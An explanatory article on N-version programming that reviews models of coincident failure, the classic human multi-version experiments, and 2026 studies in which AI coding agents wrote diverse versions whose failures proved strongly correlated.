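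The programs failed together because of an OR gate, which outputs "true" if at least one of several conditions is true. If a program miscalculates one condition, its output is still right whenever another condition is true, so the mistake shows only when all the others are false. Bishop compares the gate to a shutter, which opens for both programs at once and exposes their mistakes because they receive the same input.

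Let P0 be the probability that the shutter is open. Suppose that one program miscalculates its condition with probability a and the other with probability b, independently of each other and of the shutter. Their visible failure rates are P0 × a and P0 × b. Both visibly fail with probability P0 × a × b. Multiplying the visible failure rates, as one would if the failures were independent, gives P0² × a × b. The programs therefore fail together 1/P0 times as often as predicted. (In Bishop's version P0 is the probability that a fault-free program outputs "false", which makes the result approximate.)

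For example, suppose the shutter is open on 1% of inputs and each program miscalculates its condition 5% of the time. Each program then visibly fails on 0.05% of inputs, and both fail on 0.0025%, which is a hundred times the 0.000025% predicted if their failures were independent. The factor of a hundred doesn't depend on the 5%, which explains why unrelated faults had such similar ratios.

The worked cases follow the same rule, with the share of hard inputs in place of P0. When 10% of inputs were hard, pairs failed together ten times as often as predicted. When 6.25% were hard, they failed together sixteen times as often as predicted. The mathematics is the same whether the programmers struggled with those inputs or the inputs only exposed their mistakes. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) therefore describes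 difficulty more precisely as "propensity to fail".

Many other operations mask errors. A program that outputs the larger of two numbers hides a mistake in the smaller one, unless the mistake makes it the larger. An IF statement hides mistakes in the branch the program doesn't take. Bishop argues that some masking occurs in all programs, because they reduce many values to fewer.

Knight and Leveson's launch interceptor problem has many OR gates. A program checking whether any two consecutive radar points are too far apart, for example, can misjudge one pair and still give the right answer because another pair meets the condition. Bishop reports an analysis in which such masking of errors could multiply joint failures in this problem by one or two orders of magnitude, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. That range covers the excess Knight and Leveson found, so part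 of their result may be specific to the task they chose, but probably not all of it. Several of their programmers made equivalent mistakes, and versions of programs with little scope for masking have also failed together.

One of those programs measured an aircraft's acceleration and had to detect and ignore broken sensors. Two dissimilar faults in the part that detects broken sensors produced many joint failures. According to Bishop, either fault was likely to show when a sensor's status changed, so versions with different faults failed at the same time.

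The reactor programs also contained pairs of faults that never caused a joint failure, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Similarly, a verifier whose only errors are missed violations and one whose only errors are false accusations can never both be wrong about the same site.

### Making different inputs hard

The Eckhardt–Lee model describes teams that work however they like, so all their versions come from the same population. The alternative is forced diversity, which requires teams to use different languages, algorithms or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to include forced diversity in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

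Let θA be the difficulty function of one development process and θB that of another. On a given input x, a version from each process fails with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both versions fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if inputs that are hard for process A tend to be hard for process B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. If the two processes are the same, the covariance is the variance, as in the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

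Suppose each of the two processes has its own set of hard inputs, 10% of the total, on which its versions fail half the time. Two versions, one from each process, can fail together only on inputs in both sets.

| Inputs that are hard for both processes | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (the sets are identical) | 2.5% |
| 5% (half of each set) | 1.25% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.25% |
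| None | 0% |

Halving the overlap halves the joint failures, but still leaves five times as many as there would be if the programs failed independently. The number falls to that level only if an input that is hard for process A is no more likely than any other input to be hard for process B. Using two programming languages will not achieve this if people make mistakes on the same special cases in both. Error masking can also make failures coincide. If the problem includes an OR gate, mistakes masked by the gate show up on the same inputs in every language, unless the engineers also compare the values that go into the gate.

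Different processes are still worth having when the covariance is positive. The square of θA(x) − θB(x) is never negative, and averaging it over inputs gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]) / 2.

So a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair made entirely by process A and a pair made entirely by process B. Littlewood therefore advises building the mixed pair if those two matched pairs would be equally reliable. He illustrates this with invented data on two types of hardware component, for which the mathematics is nearly identical. The mixed pair fails 6.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for the matched pairs. If the components failed independently, the mixed pair would fail 2.9% of the time.

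The advice depends on the two processes being about equally good. A process with very different hard inputs may also produce much worse programs, though even a much worse program can reduce joint failures. Bishop and colleagues point out, following Littlewood and Miller, that if all inputs are equally hard for one member of a pair, the two fail independently, however much difficulty varies for the other. For example, two versions from the process whose programs fail half the time on 10% of inputs fail together on 2.5% of inputs. If one is replaced by a much cruder version that fails on 30% of inputs, equally often on easy and hard ones, the pair fails together on only 5% × 30% = 1.5%, but disagrees on about a third of all inputs. With a replacement that failed on 60% of inputs, the joint failure rate would be 3%, higher than for the original pair.

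Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system fails only if every version fails, it is best, other things being equal, to use all the available development processes and spread the versions as evenly as possible among them. With five versions and three processes, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no simple rule for majority voting among three versions, except under conditions that nobody could check in practice.

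Using different development processes can make a majority vote less reliable, as an extreme example shows. Suppose that all versions from process A fail on one set of inputs, all versions from B on a second set, and all versions from C on a third. Each set contains 5% of all inputs. Versions from A and B both fail on 2.5% of inputs, those from A and C on another 2.5%, and those from B and C on another 2.5%. With one version from each process, no input makes all three fail, so a system that needed only one correct version would never fail. But a majority vote would be wrong on 7.5% of inputs, compared with 5% for three versions from process A.

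It is doubtful that forced diversity can make the covariance negative in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system.

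### From averages to a particular system

Both models describe averages over programs that might have been written, but an engineer has to judge the two or three that exist, and a particular pair can be much better or worse than average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions might never fail together even if they came from a population whose programs, on average, fail together at least as often as independent programs would, just as two heads in a row don't show that a coin is biased.

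The difficulty function is also practically impossible to measure for software. Estimating θ(x) for even one input would require many versions of the same program, and a real project has two or three. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the models as a way to think about diversity. The models give a reason to prefer different development processes, but they don't provide a numerical estimate for use in a safety case.

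Even the advice to choose processes with different weaknesses is hard to follow. A manager who knows the weaknesses of two processes usually knows where people make mistakes with them, but not how often those mistakes cause failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, warn that a precaution might bring no practical gain because the shared faults it prevents rarely cause failures.

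Littlewood and his co-authors also examined a more radical form of diversity, in which the versions receive different data. For example, one half of a reactor protection system might use temperature readings and the other pressure readings. Many engineers think this is more effective than writing two programs for the same readings, and Littlewood and his co-authors agree that it is a good way to pursue reliability. But it doesn't justify assuming that the versions fail independently, because an emergency that is hard to recognise from temperature may also be hard to recognise from pressure.

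Even partial knowledge of which inputs are hard can improve an estimate of joint failure. Testers can sort inputs into classes, measure each version's failure rate in each class, multiply the rates within the class, and add up the results, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose that they can't identify the 10% of inputs that are hard, but can tell that all of them lie within a suspicious 20%. Each version fails on a quarter of the suspicious inputs, so the calculation gives 20% × 0.25² = 1.25%. This is half the true rate of 2.5%, but high enough to show that the 0.25% estimate, which assumes independence, is far too optimistic. Inputs within a class usually vary in difficulty too, so the true rate is usually higher than the calculated one. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator could use the calculation to limit how much reliability a developer may claim.

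Bishop and colleagues worked out an upper bound on how often both protection channels of a reactor would fail together, where one channel contained software and the other only hardware. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware would fail in each of fewer than twenty types of emergency, but for the software they had only an overall average. In the worst case, the software's failures all fall on the types of emergency that the hardware handles worst. As an invented example, suppose that the hardware fails 20% of the time in a type that makes up 5% of emergencies, and 1% of the time in all others. If the software fails in 2% of emergencies overall and the two channels fail independently, both fail in about 0.04% of emergencies. At worst, both fail in 2% × 20% = 0.4%. Even this bound assumes that the channels fail independently within each type of emergency, and if they don't, the true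 figure could be higher.

The remaining option is to test the complete system, which takes many tests if the system needs to be very reliable. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one input in 1,000 requires about 4,600 realistic test inputs without a failure. For one in 10,000, it requires about 46,000, and having two versions instead of one doesn't reduce the number.

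## Other experiments with human programmers, and how much voting still helped

Knight and Leveson studied one small program, so their result alone cannot show how often versions of other programs fail together. It also doesn't settle whether voting is worthwhile, since a vote can remove most failures even when they are far from independent. The usual measure of this benefit is the gain, which is the average failure rate of a single version divided by the failure rate of the voting system.

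Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how much voting helped with Knight and Leveson's own programs. They formed every possible triple from the 27 versions and let the majority in each triple decide. On average, a single version failed on 698 of the million inputs and a triple on 37, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, or about 95%. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640 (calculated from the published failure counts). A later calculation by Knight and Leveson, cited in van der Meulen's *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), put the factor between 20 and 50.

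These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out in their review of the models that some triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions. No triple could beat the six versions that never failed, but nobody could have known in advance which versions those would be.

### Faults that begin in the specification

The three teams in the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), whose reactor protection programs revealed error masking, had experienced programmers and good quality control. Researchers ran the finished programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs (back-to-back testing). According to Bishop, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five were in only one version, because the teams had read the requirements differently, and two were in two versions each. Bishop writes that the gain from voting approached what independence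 predicts, but three versions form only one group of three, so this is weak evidence.

When researchers repeated the project, back-to-back testing found 31 of 33 distinct faults. It also exposed a fault in the original programs, which everyone had considered perfect. Several of them shared the fault because the acceptance test was wrong.

The German KFK experiment shows why specification faults matter so much for voting. Three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program in three languages. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Teams tend to catch their own design and coding mistakes early, but they are less likely to notice that a document they all trust is incomplete. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

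Avizienis's group at UCLA tried to fix this in the six-language study of an automatic landing program. When a team found a problem in the specification, the organisers sent a correction to all the teams and checked that each had acted on it. Only two shared faults occurred. Bishop attributes one to illegible text in the specification and the other to a failure to act on a correction.

This is good evidence that careful organisation reduces shared specification faults, but without published failure rates, we don't know by how much. In their reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson also pointed out that UCLA's voting method requires the versions to be more alike. The voter compared intermediate results and could repair a failed version by giving it the other versions' internal values. This works only if all versions store the same values, and the UCLA researchers concluded that programmers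 should not introduce "underground" variables that the voter could not check.

### NASA's twenty versions

The largest experiment of the period began in 1985, when NASA had twenty teams of two each write a program that measures acceleration while ignoring broken sensors. The program takes readings from eight accelerometers mounted on the four sloping faces of a half-octahedron. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) analysed the twenty versions, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

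Ten versions had no known fault, but the others often shared the same mistakes. In *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, Leslie Walker and Alper Caglayan traced the most widespread mistake to five versions from three universities. To find a bad sensor, the program compares the four faces in pairs, for a total of six comparisons. One bad face should make its three comparisons fail, but a comparison between two good faces can also go out of tolerance, bringing the total to four failures. Five teams had not handled that case properly. Three of them had also wrongly assumed that any three failed comparisons must have a face in common.

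Related mistakes of this kind explained why 14 pairs of versions failed together more often than chance would predict. Walker and Caglayan listed another 17 pairs whose mistakes were unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs, such as those with very little tolerance between the faces. On six of about 920,000 inputs, eight of the twenty versions failed together.

Bishop reports that an average triple failed only about 4 times less often than a single version. Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure rates of 0.6% for a single version and 0.02% for a triple, so the triple failed 30 times less often. The figures differ so much because the gain depends heavily on what the sensors are doing, as Littlewood and colleagues' breakdown shows.

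| Sensors already broken | Another sensor fails now | Single version fails | Triple fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.007% | 0.002% | 4.3 |
| 1 | No | 0.004% | 0.002% | 2.1 |
| 2 | No | 0.008% | 0.002% | 4.9 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.05% | 0.01% | 3.4 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.64% | 0.01% | 64 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.9% | 0.24% | 12 |

Bishop's figure is close to the gains when no new sensor fails, which is presumably the normal condition in flight. The large gains occurred because two of the twenty versions caused about 97% of all failures (calculated from Walker and Caglayan's counts), nearly all of them when a sensor failed after others had already broken. Voting is very good at suppressing one or two bad programs, because they do harm only in a triple that contains both of them, or one of them and another version that fails on the same input. In the other conditions the versions seldom failed, but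 a large proportion of their failures were shared, and voting could do little about those.

The triples also differed greatly in how much they reduced failures. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of them masked every failure. About 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less.

### Better specifications and longer tests

The University of Iowa and Rockwell ran a study with a revised form of the UCLA method, again on automatic flight control. Bishop counts 15 versions, 12 of which were in the fault analysis. The specification was evidently much clearer than NASA's, since each team asked an average of 11 questions about it, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. No faults caused by the specification remained after acceptance testing.

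The programs went through two acceptance tests. After the first, they had about 0.5 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with 1 in the NASA programs and 3 in Knight and Leveson's. Only two faults had occurred in more than one version, each in exactly two. An average triple of these versions had a gain of about 13. The gain rose to about 58 when the voter also replaced an outvoted version's value with the majority's, so that the version could continue from a correct state. After the second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known fault, so any three of the 12 would have masked every failure.

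A repeat of the NASA experiment provides the clearest evidence that preparation matters. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same accelerometer program, from a specification that the earlier project had corrected. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), put every version through about 1,200 acceptance tests and then ran it on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 inputs.

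Only two pairs failed together, one on 25 inputs and the other on 32. Both included version 34, a badly organised program whose programmers had typed in some results for a particular test case instead of computing them. From these counts, an average triple would fail about 450 times less often than a single version. If the four faulty versions had failed independently, we would expect about 63 coincident failures, and there were 57. The independence assumption would therefore have given roughly the right answer here, but this may have been luck, because one pair failed together three times as often as predicted, and another pair, which should have failed together about 17 times, never did.

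The acceptance tests caught many mistakes that the Hong Kong teams shared, including some that NASA's teams had also made 17 years earlier. For example, four teams in Hong Kong and eleven of NASA's twenty forgot that the program was supposed to keep only 12 bits of each sensor reading. In both projects, the display had the most shared faults, although it was the easiest part of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers paid it too little attention. Their result also counts against the view that testing can't remove shared faults, although removing them took about 1,200 tests, 800 of them designed to exercise particular functions.

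### Why the gains differ

Bishop offers a way to compare these experiments that doesn't depend on how often faulty versions fail together. If two versions in a triple have no faults, they outvote the third whatever it does. Let p be the probability that a version has no faults. The probability that a triple has at least two faultless versions is then

p²(3 − 2p),

which is the formula for a majority of three again, applied to whole programs instead of single answers.

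| Experiment | Versions with no known fault | Triples with a faultless majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 6 of 27 | 13% | 19 |
| NASA | 10 of 20 | 50% | about 4 (2 to 64, depending on the sensors) |
| Iowa and Rockwell, after one test | 7 of 12 | 62% | 13, or 58 with error correction |
| Hong Kong | 30 of 34 | 96% | about 450 |
| Iowa and Rockwell, after both tests | 11 of 12 | 98% | no triple failed |

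(Bishop prints 68% for the Iowa and Rockwell programs after one test, but his formula gives 62%.)

The share of faultless programs explains most of the pattern. Knight and Leveson's programs are the exception, since few were faultless but voting still produced a respectable gain. One reason is that their faults were less widely shared. No fault was in more than 4 of the 27 versions, while NASA's most common fault was in 5 of 20. Bishop recalculated the odds assuming that only the most widespread fault in each experiment could make a vote fail. The odds rose to 94% for Knight and Leveson's programs and 84% for NASA's. He regards such figures as an upper bound, since different faults can also make versions fail together.

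Voting is therefore most trustworthy when most versions are already faultless. If half of all versions are faultless, a triple is no more likely than a single version to be safe from failure. If 90% are faultless, the triple's risk is about a third of a single version's, and at 99% it is about a thirtieth. Bishop concludes that diversity does not replace careful quality control.

The two states can't get this kind of safety. A short program can be entirely correct, but a verifier that is wrong about roughly 5% of sites always has some faults. A vote among three such verifiers helps only to the extent that they are wrong about different sites.

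### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Writing three versions costs more than writing one, so they should be compared with a single program that had the whole budget. In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that the three versions would still be more reliable. He accepted that their failures would be dependent, but thought the gain from voting was larger than the difference between ordinary software and the best that a single team could produce. He also argued that the advantage would grow as the reliability target rose.

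Littlewood and colleagues tested the last part of this argument on existing data. They imitated a better development process by removing Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time, starting with the worst. The gain fell from 19 to 7, then rose to 47 after nine removals and 92 after fifteen. They read this as support for Hatton, but by then only twelve versions remained, and half of those had never failed.

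The NASA data suggest the opposite. The gain there was between 2 and 5 in the conditions where versions failed least, and 12 or 64 where they failed most. This comparison has its own weakness, because it compares the same programs under easy and hard conditions rather than good programs with bad ones. Littlewood and colleagues conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. Their modelling suggested that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve. They therefore rejected Hatton's claim that several versions are always better value, without claiming the opposite.

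The obvious objection to Hatton is that one team could spend the same money on improving a single program. Bishop notes that a single program would also benefit from the extra testing and analysis. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that only one university experiment had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money.

The best reply to this objection is that testing has diminishing returns. It finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In a large set of IBM problem reports, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A second version may outvote or replace a program with such a fault even if nobody has found the fault. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version took over whenever a check rejected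 the first one's output. This prevented about 70% of the failures. If the second version doubled the cost, that is a modest return, but getting the same improvement from a single program might have cost even more.

Separating the teams has a drawback besides expense. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. It considered this communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The experiments don't show whether Boeing was right, but the specification faults found in them make its concern reasonable.

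### Thousands of contest programs

All these experiments had at most a few dozen versions. Van der Meulen obtained many more from the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid that sets programming problems and automatically marks the answers. By May 2004, people around the world, mostly of student age, had submitted about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) first analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 for sixty.

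In the first problem, a program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given a range of starting numbers, the program must find the longest such sequence. For his thesis, van der Meulen kept only each author's first attempt and ran it on thousands of inputs. The 8,069 wrong first attempts failed in 1,012 different patterns, but a few patterns were very common.

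He measured the gain of a one-out-of-two system and repeated the calculation as he removed the least reliable programs from the pool. For unreliable programs, the failures were close to independent, but this is only weakly encouraging. If two programs each fail on half of all inputs, they fail together on 25% of inputs if they are independent and on 50% at worst. That leaves little room for dependence to show, and it limits the gain to a factor of 2 unless the programs tend to fail on different inputs.

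Kelly and Avizienis's 18 programs, which failed on 27% of inputs on average, fit this pattern. Knight and Leveson's reply gives a failure rate of 20% for three programs voting together, close to the roughly 18% expected if they failed independently, so voting helped little even though the independence assumption was nearly right.

As the programs in the pool became more reliable, the gain rose but fell further short of what independence predicts. For reliable programs, the gain averaged about 100. If programs that each fail on one input in 100,000 failed independently, a pair would fail 100,000 times less often than a single program. By the same measure, Knight and Leveson's programs had a gain of about 54 (calculated from their published counts). These figures are for one-out-of-two systems, so they shouldn't be compared with the gains from majority voting.

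Combining programs in C, C++ and Pascal added little benefit. Van der Meulen found that Pascal programmers almost never made mistakes in a common kind of loop, while C and C++ programmers made many different ones. Most other mistakes occurred in all three languages.

The contest programs are tiny, even compared with those in the university experiments. Nobody kept the programmers apart, and some may have discussed the problems, but they came from many countries and had not all learned from the same teachers. Because the sample is so large, it is the best evidence on how the gain from voting changes with the programs' reliability, though not on how large that gain would be for aircraft or reactor software.

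### Systems in use

Evidence from real systems is encouraging but vague. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software fault in the airliners, railway signals and other safety-critical systems that used separately written versions. Versions had sometimes disagreed, which may mean that the vote prevented a failure, but disagreements can also come from a temporary hardware problem or from two correct programs that calculate slightly differently. Manufacturers had found some software faults and described them as non-threatening. The other safeguards on such software are so strict that a single version might have done just as well.

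Littlewood and colleagues also argue that diversity works as insurance, because software projects vary a great deal and a team that relies on one program may happen to get an unusually bad one. The experiments support this. A single version caused half of all the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and two versions caused nearly all the failures in NASA's.

Even identical copies can help, because a program's behaviour may depend on more than its current input. Tandem sold computers that ran two copies of the same software, loosely synchronised. Records from their use show that the second copy kept the system going after 82% of software failures. Many of these failures happened only in a particular state of the operating system or of other programs, and the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. In the other 18%, both copies met the same fault and the second copy did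 not keep the system going. The benefit depends on the kind of fault. When Paul Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made some of the 27 launch interceptor programs fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%.

Hatton and Andy Roberts spent four years comparing nine commercial packages that process seismic data, all written separately in the same language. Given the same data and settings, the packages disagreed in the first or second decimal place, which made the results essentially useless, but a user with only one package would have had no sign of the problem. Hatton and Roberts traced the differences to software errors and found that they were not random.

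Ilir Gashi, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini studied much larger programs. They collected bug reports for four database servers (PostgreSQL, Interbase, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle) and checked whether each bug also made any of the other products fail. According to Van der Meulen's summary of the results, very few bugs affected more than one product, and none affected more than two. Many of the bugs caused wrong behaviour without a crash. Ordinary database backup arrangements don't detect such failures, but a comparison between two products might. For one product, even running an older and a newer release together would have protected against a significant share of the faults.

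This is the most favourable evidence from full-sized software, and it weakens the suspicion that low overlap occurs only in student exercises. But a list of bugs doesn't show how often each one causes a failure. One shared bug that users trigger every day could do more damage than a hundred unshared ones they almost never trigger. The list also contains only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, and a fault that makes two products give the same wrong answer is harder to notice. Van der Meulen therefore found it hard to see how such studies could quantify the gain in reliability.

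## Programs written by AI systems

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be the cost of extra versions, which AI has largely removed. A coding agent, an AI model with tools for writing, running and correcting programs, can produce another version quickly and cheaply. The value of the extra versions still depends on how often they fail together. The software engineer Martyn Thomas raised this in June 2026 in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Thomas, 2026), posted to a mailing list about system safety. He recalled that people who learned to program in much the same way tend to overlook the same things, and suggested that AI models might share this weakness. By the end of July, three groups of researchers had published experiments on the question.

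### The launch interceptor again

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch interceptor experiment with agents in place of students. The agents received the students' specification word for word, along with worked examples and the comparison function, but no hints about algorithms. Ron and colleagues ran 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had every model write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

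Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs. They counted failures as in the 1986 experiment, but compared the outputs with their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests.

Twenty-seven versions never failed, twenty failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469. The average was 387 failures, or 0.04% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs. The two experiments used different inputs, so these rates don't show that the agents were better programmers. The coordinates of the radar points were spread evenly between −100 and 100 in 2026, but Knight reported that those in the original experiment were spread unevenly between −40 and 40. When the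 blogger Derek Jones reran four of the AI-written programs on points that lay closer together, three of them failed up to 3.9 times as often (*Impact of input distribution on faults experienced*, Shape of Code, 2026). Drawing new random points from the original distribution changed the failure counts by only 10% to 20%.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would be 115, which is 29 standard deviations lower. The AI programs were more dependent on each other than the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the excess was 3.7-fold here and tenfold there. About 85 of the 115 expected joint failures involve the single worst version, which failed so often that it would have coincided with others by chance. Without that version, about 31 joint failures would be expected, and the excess is roughly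 fourteenfold. These figures also count each input once, so they don't show how many versions failed on it, and in this experiment that number was large.

### Eighteen programs, one mistake

Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

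The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is 90 degrees or less. Otherwise, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger. For example, the points (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the input gives a radius of 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

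Flat triangles are common, but the fault seldom caused a failure, partly because of error masking. The simpler of the two conditions is met if at least one set of three points doesn't fit, so a mistake about one set makes no difference when another set really doesn't fit.

The published totals are enough to work out how many versions failed together. The calculation that follows is an inference from those totals and does not appear in the paper. Suppose that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A triple then fails on these inputs if at least two of its members belong to the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 versions to complete the triple, plus 816 ways to choose all three from the 18:

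153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 triples.

There are 17,296 possible triples in all, so the average number of failures per triple is

(5,406 / 17,296) × 419 = 130.96.

Ron and colleagues report an average of 130.99. The missing 0.03 comes from one more pair of versions, which fail together on the remaining 10 of the 429 inputs. That pair appears in 46 triples that aren't among the 5,406, which leaves 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 triples that never fail, exactly the published number. Nearly all the failures that remained after voting therefore came from one group of 18 versions, presumably because of the circumcircle mistake.

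On those 419 inputs, a version picked at random is wrong 37.5% of the time, and a triple is wrong 31% of the time. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this pattern when the difficulty function is close to zero on almost all inputs and high on a few.

The same reconstruction allows a fairer comparison with the students. Two AI-written versions picked at random failed together about 550 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with 36 times for the students' versions. When one AI-written version failed on an input, another failed on it about 15% of the time, versus 1.8% for the students' versions.

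Voting among three AI programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of about 3. The factor was 19 for the students' programs, and it would have been more than 1,000 for the AI programs if they had failed independently. Much of the AI programs' improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Among the other 47, a single program failed 173 times on average and a group of three failed 123 times.

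Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. A triple was more likely than a single version to process all million inputs without a failure (68% against 56%), and it cost little to produce. But in almost a third of the triples, at least two versions failed on the same input.

Changing the coding tool or the programming language did little to reduce identical failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool, 55% of pairs from different tools, and 55% of pairs in different languages.

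The programs weren't copies of each other, though. Jones also reran the published programs for Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) and got slightly different totals from the paper's. Fourteen programs had 421 failures each. He ran two of them, one in Rust from a Claude model and one in Pascal from an OpenAI model, on five new sets of a million inputs. Their counts differed by one or two failures on four of the sets and matched on the fifth, so the two programs had almost the same mistake, but not exactly.

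Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is plausible for a smaller group of failures involving angles. A program can compare an angle with a limit just below 180 degrees, or the complementary angle with a limit just above it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can disagree in borderline cases when the program compares numbers to only six digits. The explanation is much less plausible for the failures involving circles, because there is only one correct answer to whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson had blamed their students' shared faults on gaps in knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and the circumcircle mistake looks like the result of another such gap.

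The experiment covers one small task, with one program from each combination of model and language. Running the same agents again would probably change the counts. Newer models have since been released, and they might not confuse the two circles.

### Less than half of the possible improvement

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more tasks. They took 224 problems from programming contests and had twelve models write programs in five languages. They used three prompts. One asked for a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs for each combination of model, language and prompt, or 900 per problem. The researchers discarded the programs that failed a basic check of three tests, about 41% of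 the total. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge-case tests, which use inputs such as the largest or smallest allowed values.

To measure how much voting helped, they introduced redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the improvement expected under independence that a vote actually delivers. Let R be the probability of passing every test for a problem. Then

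effectiveness = (R of the vote − R of a single version) / (R of the vote if failures were independent − R of a single version).

If single versions solve 80% of problems, the vote solves 86%, and a vote with independent failures would solve 95%, then the effectiveness is (86 − 80)/(95 − 80), or 0.4. A value of 1 means the vote did as well as it would have with independent failures, 0 means it did no better than a single version, and a negative value means it did worse.

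Nogueira and colleagues calculated the figure for independence from each program's share of failed tests. They used these shares to find the probability that a majority passes one test, then multiplied this probability across all the tests. This method treats every test as equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects differences in difficulty, which would make even completely isolated human teams fail together. The shortfall is a fair measure of what voting loses, but it doesn't by itself show that the models resemble each other more than people do.

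Overall, a single version had a reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. If the versions had failed independently, voting with five would have reached about 0.95.

| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
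| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for several programs gave about a quarter of the possible improvement. Using different models helped much more than using different languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even asking for an unconventional solution had little effect on which tests the programs failed.

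The results depended heavily on the choice of models. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five, while a five-version vote drawn from two weak models was less reliable than a single version. A combination can also be highly effective without being highly reliable. The most reliable pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 by voting, but the better of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. On the old question of whether to use several ordinary versions or one good one, the results for these problems favour one good version, so someone who already knows which model is best may do better to use it alone.

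Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the failures of each pair of programs overlapped. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures by chance. Each pair's score is the number of standard deviations by which its shared failures exceed the number expected by chance. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and the share of pairs with a statistically significant overlap rose from 66% to 72%.

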